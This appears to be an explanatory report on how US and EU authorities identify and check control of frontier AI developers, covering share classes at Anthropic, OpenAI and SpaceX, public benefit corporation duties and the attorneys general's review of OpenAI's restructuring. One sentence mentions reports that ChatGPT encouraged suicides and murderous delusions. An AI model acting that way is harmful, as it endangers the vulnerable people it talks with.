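# Who Controls Frontier AI Developers: How US and EU Authorities Find Out and Hold Them to Account

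## What control means and which authorities deal with it

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general AI models. Training one of these models costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so few organisations can afford it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms doing it at five to ten. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Meta and Elon Musk's AI business are also frontier developers, and China has its own, including DeepSeek. Europe has few. Segal gives a count for 2024 of forty notable models from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe. European authorities therefore deal mostly with companies whose owners and directors are in another jurisdiction.

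Control of a frontier AI developer is the power to decide what the company does, including which models it trains, when it releases them, who runs the business and whether someone else may buy it. In a firm with a single owner, the owner holds that power. At OpenAI and Anthropic it is divided among several parties, partly because the founders wanted a stated mission to count alongside investors' returns.

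Written rights alone do not settle who controls a company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the right to do. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted him out left. The episode showed that people without a vote on the board could undo its decision. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, also takes it as a warning that bodies set up to oversee these companies may be weaker than they look.

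### Five sources of control

Five different things can give someone a hold over a developer, and they need not go together.

Economic ownership is a right to a share of a company's profits and value. It usually, but not always, comes with votes. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, studied the deals between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them computing power. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites press reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic after investing $8 billion and $2.55 billion, respectively.

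Shareholders vote on decisions at their meetings, including the election of directors where no other rule applies. A company can give some classes of shares more votes than others, so an owner with a minority stake can hold a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

The right to appoint and remove directors matters because directors, not shareholders, run a company or choose the people who do. This right can belong to a body that owns little or none of the company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of the equity in OpenAI's business but appoints every director. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) ties this power to a special class of shares.

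Veto and approval rights let their holder block a decision but not make one. Investors often negotiate them by contract. Some only protect a small investor from unfair treatment, for instance by stopping the majority from changing the rights attached to that investor's shares. Others give the investor influence over how the business is run, such as a veto over the budget or the dismissal of the chief executive.

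Finally, a developer may depend on a partner for money or computing power. If it cannot train its next model without one supplier, it has reason to listen to that supplier, regardless of who owns its shares. The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies' agreements required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. Some agreements also included exclusivity, a right to be consulted or advance notice of important decisions. Both the contracts and the technical work of moving could make it costly to change supplier. Partners used their consultation rights to varying degrees. The staff's evidence from the companies ends in September 2024, and the staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

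An invented company, Larkspur, shows how different parties can hold each of the five. Of its 100 million shares, outside investors own 80 million that carry one vote each, two founders own 15 million that carry ten votes each, and a cloud company owns 5 million that carry no votes. The founders thus own 15% of Larkspur but cast 150 million of its 230 million votes, about 65%. A trust holds no ordinary shares, but the charter lets it appoint and remove three of the five directors, and the founders have enough votes to fill the other two seats. One outside investor, with 4 million shares, has a contract that bars Larkspur from borrowing heavily or dismissing its chief executive without that investor's consent. The cloud company supplies all of Larkspur's computing power and can end the arrangement on ninety days' notice.

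Now suppose that the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees think dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release themselves, but they can install three directors who will. Those three can outvote the founders' two directors, even though the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. If the new majority tries to dismiss the chief executive, however, an investor with 4% of the shares can block it. The other outside investors own 76% of the company and bear most of the cost of a delay, but have almost no say in it. The cloud company has no vote, yet it could halt Larkspur's training within a season. Who controls Larkspur therefore depends on the decision being made.

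Some legal tests already reflect this. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments on security grounds, works from a definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*. It covers power over a company's important matters whether or not the holder uses it, and whether it comes from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal pact. The worked examples attached to it pay little attention to percentages:

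- A foreign fund with 7% of the votes and a right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control.
- So does an investor with 9% and a veto over dismissing senior executives.
- An investor with 13% and one seat out of seven on the board does not, if its other rights are only the standard protections for a minority.
- In a partnership, a general partner with 2% and sole authority over important decisions has control, while two partners with 49% each have none. Give those two a veto over major investments and the choice of the fund's representatives on company boards, and all three have it.

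By that standard Larkspur's 4% investor, if foreign, would probably count as a controller.

### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

The right to appoint directors does not include the right to give them orders. Directors owe legal duties, which depend on the organisation's legal form. Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there.

In an ordinary company, directors must try to maximise its long-term value for the stockholders. According to the summary of the cases in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), they may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When directors sell control of the company, their duty narrows to getting the best value reasonably available, a rule called Revlon after a 1986 judgment. Stockholders enforce these duties by suing, often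 on the company's behalf. Directors who held back a profitable model purely for the public's sake would have to argue that doing so benefits stockholders in the long run, though in practice courts give them a good deal of room to make that argument.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted that benefit, including objectives, standards and facts. It does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

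Enforcement is the weak point because directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so those people cannot sue over the balance. Only stockholders can sue, which rules out an attorney general who owns no shares. The stockholders must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The difference between these thresholds is large for a frontier developer. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) uses a hypothetical value of $2 trillion for Anthropic, at which 2% would be $40 billion. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a $2 million stake is enough to sue.

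Stockholders who do get to court must also overcome a statute that treats directors as having met their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some sensible person could endorse. A Delaware court issued the first written decision applying these rules to a PBC's directors in July 2026, thirteen years after the form was created. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the independent directors who had approved the deal. The court dismissed the case, holding that the Revlon duty to seek the best value for stockholders alone does not bind a PBC's directors, who must balance stockholders' interests against others.

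*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) concludes that informed, unconflicted boards acting for a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it would equally protect informed, unconflicted directors who gave safety little weight. The MPower stockholders complained only about the financial side of the deal, so the court did not have to examine how the directors had weighed the public benefit. The PBC form permits a board to put its mission ahead of profit but does much less to require it.

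A charity has no owners. Its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents, and the state attorney general acts for the people it serves, who are often too many or too scattered to go to court. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general as their representative. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The office can sue, recover its costs from the defendants and suspend a charity's registration. The section also mentions "public benefit corporations", which in California are a type of nonprofit, not the Delaware for-profit form. So a developer with a charity above it, as OpenAI has, is open to a kind of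 public supervision that does not apply to a standalone PBC.

### Which authority asks which question

No single office examines all five sources of control. Each authority asks its own question under its own statute, and most can act only after a particular event.

| Authority | Question | Main law | What brings the authority in |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Is a charity keeping to its purpose and guarding its assets? Has a company misled consumers? | State charity and consumer law | A charity in the structure, or unfair or deceptive conduct |
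| FTC and Justice Department | Could an acquisition, or a director shared between rivals, reduce competition? | Clayton Act, FTC Act | A deal, a shared director, or an FTC study |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Have investors received accurate information, including on who holds the votes? | Securities Act of 1933, Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | A sale of securities or a stock market listing |
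| CFIUS | Does a foreign investor gain control or sensitive access that endangers national security? | Section 721 of the Defense Production Act | A foreign investor |
| European Commission, merger staff | Does someone gain decisive influence over a company, and would that significantly impede competition? | EU Merger Regulation | A large enough transaction |
| European Commission, AI Office | Does the provider of a general-purpose model meet its duties? | EU AI Act | A model on the EU market |
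| EU member states | Does a foreign investment threaten security or public order? | National screening laws within an EU framework | A foreign investor in a local company |
| State offices under frontier AI laws | Has the developer filed the reports and disclosures that the law requires? | California's SB 53, New York's General Business Law | A model and a company above set thresholds |

Some of these powers only let authorities gather information. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order a company to answer written questions about its organisation, management and relations with other companies. FTC staff obtained the cloud agreements through orders sent to five companies in January 2024. Their report came out a year later, with the confidential parts removed or made anonymous. Without such an order, or a stock market listing that forces disclosure to investors, outsiders learn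 little. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to disclose much.

No US or EU authority has a general power to decide who may control an AI developer. Each authority in the table has a narrower power. Competition authorities can oppose a purchase because it harms competition, but not because the buyer is reckless. CFIUS reviews foreign investments, including, according to the Treasury Department, some that fall short of control, but it cannot review a purchase by an American buyer acting alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission can require a prospectus to disclose a founder's voting power but cannot decide whether the founder should have it. Attorneys general supervise control of a business only when a charity holds it. The AI Office can act against a provider over its models, but its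 power does not extend to who owns the provider. US bank regulators do have a general power over who controls a bank. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, anyone who wants to take over a bank must notify the regulator, which can refuse on grounds that include the buyer's competence and integrity.

The new state laws on frontier AI do not fill the gap. *California SB 53* (2025) imposes duties concerning catastrophic risk, safety reports and incidents. Its rule for deciding whose revenue counts towards a developer's size uses "control" in the corporate sense but does not define it. New York comes closer with the *Large frontier developer disclosure* section of its General Business Law, which from 1 January 2027 bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners. A private company must list every owner with 5% or more, and a publicly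 traded one only those with 50% or more. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, but the section gives the state no ground for rejecting an owner.

Federal policy also addresses developers' conduct rather than their ownership. VandeHei and Allen describe a largely voluntary system in which the companies police themselves with President Trump's approval. In October 2026, however, the White House insisted that developers report security incidents and repair the harm. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to regulate the company instead of the individual model, focus on its procedures and activities rather than on who owns it.

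Authorities have still shaped control by attaching conditions to something a developer needed from them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could not choose OpenAI's directors, but she could object to OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the commitments she required in exchange for not objecting, including that the nonprofit keep the sole power to appoint the new company's board.

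## Working out who controls a developer

Before an authority can attach conditions to someone's power over a developer, it needs to know who has that power and over which decisions. Most of the evidence is in a handful of legal documents. An official, or anyone else with some patience, can go through them in five steps:

1. Read the charter, which creates the classes of shares and sets out the rights of each, and the prospectus, in which a company describes itself to investors when it offers shares to the public.
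2. Count the votes separately for each kind of decision, because a share may carry a vote on one matter and none on another.
3. Find out who appoints the directors and who can remove them. These may be different people.
4. List the vetoes, including any in private agreements that the charter only refers to.
5. Ask who could really use each power: whether the seats are filled, whether the holders would agree, and what everyone else could do in reply.

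Authorities can establish formal control, meaning the rights a court would enforce, by reading and counting. Effective control is what the holders of those rights could achieve in practice, and assessing it takes judgment as well as documents.

### What a stock market listing brings into the open

A private company's charter does not fully show who controls it. In early October 2026, before Anthropic had published a prospectus, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the charter who elected each of the company's seven directors. The charter also referred to a voting agreement that apparently included the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board. Neither that agreement nor the trust's own governing document was public, so loops could not rule out that the agreement obliged the trust to choose directors in a certain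 way.

US securities law closes some of these gaps when a company goes public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It must explain the voting rights of each class of shares, list the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone with more than 5% of a voting class, and describe any arrangement it knows of that might later change who controls it. It must also publicly file its charter, its bylaws and its most important contracts.

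A prospectus needs a separate section on related-party dealings, which are transactions between the company and its directors, executives, large shareholders or their close relatives, above a threshold long set at $120,000. For example, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals between companies under common control, so Musk was on both sides each time. OpenAI's Sam Altman also has investments in other companies, and an OpenAI prospectus would have to disclose any sizeable dealings with those companies if he had a material interest in the dealings.

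After listing, a company must file annual reports and, before each shareholder meeting, send out a statement that updates the list of its large owners. It must report a change of control, or the departure of a director or top executive, within four business days. Investors whose holdings exceed 5% of a class of voting shares must file their own reports. An authority investigating a listed developer can therefore start from a fairly current public record.

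The SEC has no say over who should hold the votes, so its staff check only that the disclosure is complete and clear, and they can ask for changes before the sale goes ahead. Anthropic, which went through this process in 2026, announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, published the filing on 26 October and listed on 19 November. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. European practice is similar. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, approved the document only as complete, comprehensible and consistent.

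Stock exchanges add governance rules, but these are weakest for the companies with the most concentrated power. Nasdaq, where SpaceX and Anthropic applied to list, treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for its directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it can let insiders set executives' pay and choose board candidates. It still needs an independent audit committee, and its status does not exempt it from the SEC's disclosure rules. SpaceX said it would use the exemptions. Anthropic also describes itself as a controlled company, although the founders who hold most of its general votes do not choose most of its directors.

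### OpenAI: a minority owner appoints every director

Investigators have less to read about OpenAI because it has not yet gone public. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, described a listing as expected in June 2026. OpenAI was still disclosing little when Stokel-Walker examined its governance in November. The best public evidence comes from its October 2025 recapitalisation, a restructuring that created OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business.

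Microsoft then held about 27% of the equity, the OpenAI Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors some 47%. These stakes don't show who controls the company, because the Foundation's power over the board comes from special shares, called Class N. Even if Microsoft, the employees and every other investor voted together, they could not elect one director, despite holding 74% of the equity. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation keeps this power for as long as it holds the Class N shares.

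The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint directors, but only "power" to remove them. This leaves open whether someone else can also remove a director, so an investigator would check OpenAI Group's charter. Under the memorandum, the arrangement could end if the Foundation gave up its Class N shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to do.

The equity figures are more than a year old. Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026. Microsoft's 27% dates from the recapitalisation, and any shares OpenAI has sold to other investors since would have reduced it. Neither stake affects who appoints the directors. Ownership filings under New York's new law should give more reliable figures for the larger stakes.

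The Foundation therefore controls OpenAI on paper, but its control in practice depends on whether its directors would ever act against the company's management. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were nearly identical and that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Because the boards overlap, Foundation directors who used their power to remove OpenAI Group's directors would mostly be removing themselves. The two Foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

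### Anthropic: one body for the board, another for most other votes

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock. The class letters have no standard meaning across companies. For example, Class N carries the decisive power at OpenAI but almost no votes at Anthropic.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
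| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the powers of the trust and the founders cannot be added together because they are not percentages of the same vote. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders have enough votes to decide who fills the other three seats and whether ordinary shareholder resolutions pass. If the board splits over whether to dismiss the chief executive, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. Under Delaware law, selling the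 whole company would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each prevent it.

The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the equity. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven holds about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly 10%. Class F gives them 50.1% of the general vote, and their Class A shares bring the total to about 55% or more. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this equity. If all of them do, their stake will shrink to about 2%, but the Class F share will still cast 50.1% of the votes, even if the company issues new shares.

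Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use that vote, so no single founder controls it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not among them. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide.

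The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Because this depends on the number of founders rather than a date, the arrangement could last for decades. It could also become more concentrated, since with three founders left, two would be enough to direct 50.1% of the general vote. The trust's share has no end date at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as their share lasts, and the trust after that.

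#### Whether the trust can use its majority

The trust is supposed to have five trustees but had four when the prospectus came out. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic says trustees own no equity and take no share of profits. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. That keeps investors out of the selection, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

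The trust's right to elect four directors, a majority of the board, gives it less control if it leaves one of those seats empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty in October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders. If the two groups had disagreed, the charter of the time would have let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

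By Popular AI's reading, the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before it took certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It is unclear whether the release of a dangerous model would have to go to the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule requiring this.

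The trust's power also depends on who can take it away. Anthropic said early on that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* described one version of the threshold, which included separate majorities of the founders' voting shares and of an early class of investors' shares. By October 2026 the charter contained no such override. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's agreement as well as large majorities of shareholders, so loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

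The prospectus introduced a new party, the employees, who vote on certain protections through their Class E shares. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Few boards are as independent of outside investors as the trust is, but on this reading it is much less independent of the people who work at Anthropic.

### SpaceX: one person on both counts

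SpaceX is a far simpler case. Its Class A shares have one vote each and its Class B shares have ten. investingLive (2026) reports from the May 2026 filing that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes before the public offering.

Those percentages fit together if there were about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Those 186 shares carry 960 votes, 100 from Class A and 860 from Class B. Musk would hold 12.3 of the Class A shares and roughly 80.5 of the Class B shares, which gives him about half of the shares in these two classes and about 817 votes, or 85%. A letter from overseers of investment funds, which Fortune (2026) described, used earlier figures of 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes.

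The offering was going to reduce Musk's percentage, since SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million new Class A shares. The 1 June draft left his percentage after the sale blank but stated that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes. He would also control the board, because Class B holders elect a majority of directors on their own and his combined votes decide who fills the other seats.

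According to Fortune, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He holds most of those shares, so no one else can dismiss him. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, answer to boards that someone else appoints, although those boards may be friendly to them.

Musk's influence also extends to a competitor. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) lists a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Anthropic's share classes don't show that connection, so a search for who controls a developer should also cover its contracts.

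The other two large American developers resemble SpaceX more than Anthropic, because their founders hold most of the votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares.

### November 2023: a board uses its power and loses it

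Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 is the best example so far of the gap between formal and effective control. OpenAI's nonprofit directors controlled the for-profit business beneath them, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on the board. The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with them. According to Gioino, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had left, the board would still have had full legal control of OpenAI, but the organisation would have had almost no staff.

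OpenAI's directors gave way because the staff could leave together and a partner was ready to take them in. No court had overruled the directors, and no shareholder had voted them out. An authority relying on an accurate chart of the company's votes and appointment rights that week would have expected the directors to win. It could have identified the pressure from the staff and the partner by asking where the staff might go and who paid for the company's computing power.

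People use Altman's dismissal as evidence about safety oversight, so the reason for it also matters. Gioino reports that safety concerns played a part. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review for OpenAI found instead that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. If the review is right, the crisis is good evidence that a board without allies cannot dismiss a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop a dangerous model.

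In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and are accountable if they fail to. They call a power to stop a decision "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it, and that description fits the present powers of both the Foundation and the Anthropic trust.

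The rules on foreign investment take the opposite approach and count a power over a company's important decisions even if its holder never uses it. An authority that fears what an investor might do should count unused powers, because the harm could come the first time someone uses one. But an authority that relies on trustees or a safety committee to prevent harm has reason to give a power little credit until it has seen that power work. A power can be tested without a full-scale crisis. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which would also include cases in which management backed down before anyone had to issue an order.

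The coalition that defeated OpenAI's board needed employees to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, a similar coalition of founders and staff at Anthropic could overrule the trust more easily, by voting.

### Whether founders or trustees should have this power

Supporters of a trust base their case on the incentives of ordinary shareholders, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed Anthropic's version, explains. The founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful, at a time when little constrained the companies building it. Directors who depend on investors for their seats would be under pressure to release products early. Anthropic presents the trustees' lack of a financial interest as the remedy, because it frees them to weigh the public's interests alongside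 those of stockholders.

A related argument for founder control is that it gives a company time. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Founders with 50.1% of the votes can do so with little fear of a revolt. There is also some evidence that investors do not suffer. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

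I would not rely heavily on that comparison. Founders can insist on extra votes mainly when investors are very eager to buy, so the companies with this structure may just have been the ones that already looked best. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that may last for decades. And share prices measure investors' gains, not how careful the founders were with a dangerous technology.

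The fund overseers who wrote about SpaceX objected on the principle that votes should match the money at risk. They argued that SpaceX's other shareholders bear most of the risk, while Musk can ignore them. The worry for the public is instead that a founder with a secure majority could make a reckless decision that nobody inside the company could reverse.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino summarises, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School make the most detailed case against what they call mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. States withdrew pension money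 from Unilever, and its market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months, although an unpopular takeover bid also hurt the shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, so the board's decision led to the outcome it was meant to prevent.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the directors who distrusted him left. He doubts that the recapitalisation fixed the problem. He thinks the present directors may be unlikely to do anything drastic, but are hardly more constrained than those of 2023. He adds that a structure also has to work with successors, who may be less agreeable. The evidence is limited because he and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried such guardians, and the third, Anthropic, has yet to face a real conflict.

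They nevertheless thought Anthropic's design was better because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Fried argues that trustees who know this will back off before they do serious damage. AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, had objected to the same feature, arguing that if stockholders can rewrite or abolish the trust, Anthropic has not shown that the trust could do anything they dislike. The more an override protects investors from reckless trustees, the less the trustees can check investors.

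Both arguments predate the prospectus, which changed who holds power. It warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of shareholder votes. If founders and employees now hold the override, as Mowshowitz believes, the trustees have less to fear from outside investors and more to fear from Anthropic's staff. Most of those staff are paid partly in shares, so they may want much the same things as investors. But they also know more than any investor about what the models can do, and some joined out of concern about the risks.

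## Reviewing a restructuring under charity law

Anthropic's founders, investors and trustees could settle the trust's powers among themselves. When OpenAI wanted to change its structure, it also had to satisfy two state attorneys general, because a charity controlled the business and attorneys general supervise charities. Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware spent more than a year reviewing the plan and changed it considerably, although neither sued to stop it.

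### Why two states could review it

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit without shares, and it also registered as a charity in California (OpenAI, 2017). Delaware law governs the duties of the nonprofit's directors, so Delaware's attorney general can enforce them. California also has authority over OpenAI because its charity supervision act covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

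Both offices protect charitable assets, meaning property that a charity may use only for its stated purpose. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers described these assets as mainly the nonprofit's equity in the for-profit arm. A restructuring that rewrote the terms of that equity would therefore change the charity's main asset.

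OpenAI did not need a licence from either state, but an attorney general who thought the plan would misuse charitable assets could investigate and sue. A judge would have made the final decision. OpenAI's lawyers declined to debate how far California's authority over a Delaware nonprofit extended, saying they were cooperating with both offices, so the review left that question open. Bonta's office considered OpenAI's federal tax exemption a matter for the Internal Revenue Service. California can also let a private person, called a relator, sue in the attorney general's place, but according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), Bonta's office refused this status to Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis in April 2025.

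### From the first plan to the agreements

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit arm that capped returns for investors and employees. Profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI had warned investors that its mission came before any obligation to make money.

In September 2024, Altman told staff that OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company the following year (Fortune, 2024). Jennings opened her review on 9 October in response to news of the plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) described her letter to OpenAI's lawyers, which asked for more information. Her office also hired outside counsel and its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI's advisers to judge the price. In California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues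 Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his own investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it would have begun around spring 2024.

OpenAI (2024) published the first plan on 27 December. Under it, a PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity.

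The plan would also have removed most of the attorneys general's power over the business. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, points out that they would have supervised a charity with a minority stake and no say over AI models. The campaign's organisers include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The new PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit. OpenAI attributed the decision to hearing from civic leaders and to talks with both attorneys general, whereas the Delaware Department of Justice attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. By both accounts, the regulators played a part in the change, but neither shows how much the campaigners contributed.

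The revised plan did not settle what the PBC's directors would owe to the mission. Not For Private Gain objected in May that the directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless the company's charter imposed one. Responding to a separate petition that month, OpenAI's lawyers said that the nonprofit would appoint the directors and could remove them at any time, and that major decisions would need its consent. They also confirmed that the directors would balance the mission against other interests, as PBC law requires. The final agreements put the mission first in safety and security decisions but not in others, which gave the campaigners part of what they wanted.

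The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI on product safety. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, they told the board in a letter that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this requirement. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes the letter and suggests that OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT, along with private negotiations, helped persuade the attorneys general not to challenge the restructuring.

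OpenAI gave California notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. The memorandum is dated 27 October. On 28 October, Jennings announced her decision and Taylor (2025) announced the completed recapitalisation in *Built to benefit everyone*.

### What OpenAI promised California

The agreement with the California Attorney General has 28 clauses. The first 21 are mostly commitments by OpenAI, the 22nd is Bonta's promise not to object, and the last six deal with the agreement's legal effect.

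Several clauses protect the Foundation's control. Besides appointing OpenAI Group's directors, the Foundation must give written approval before OpenAI Group can do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the part of its charter that states its mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
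- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

Without the approvals concerning shares, OpenAI Group could leave the Foundation's special shares in place but give other people similar powers.

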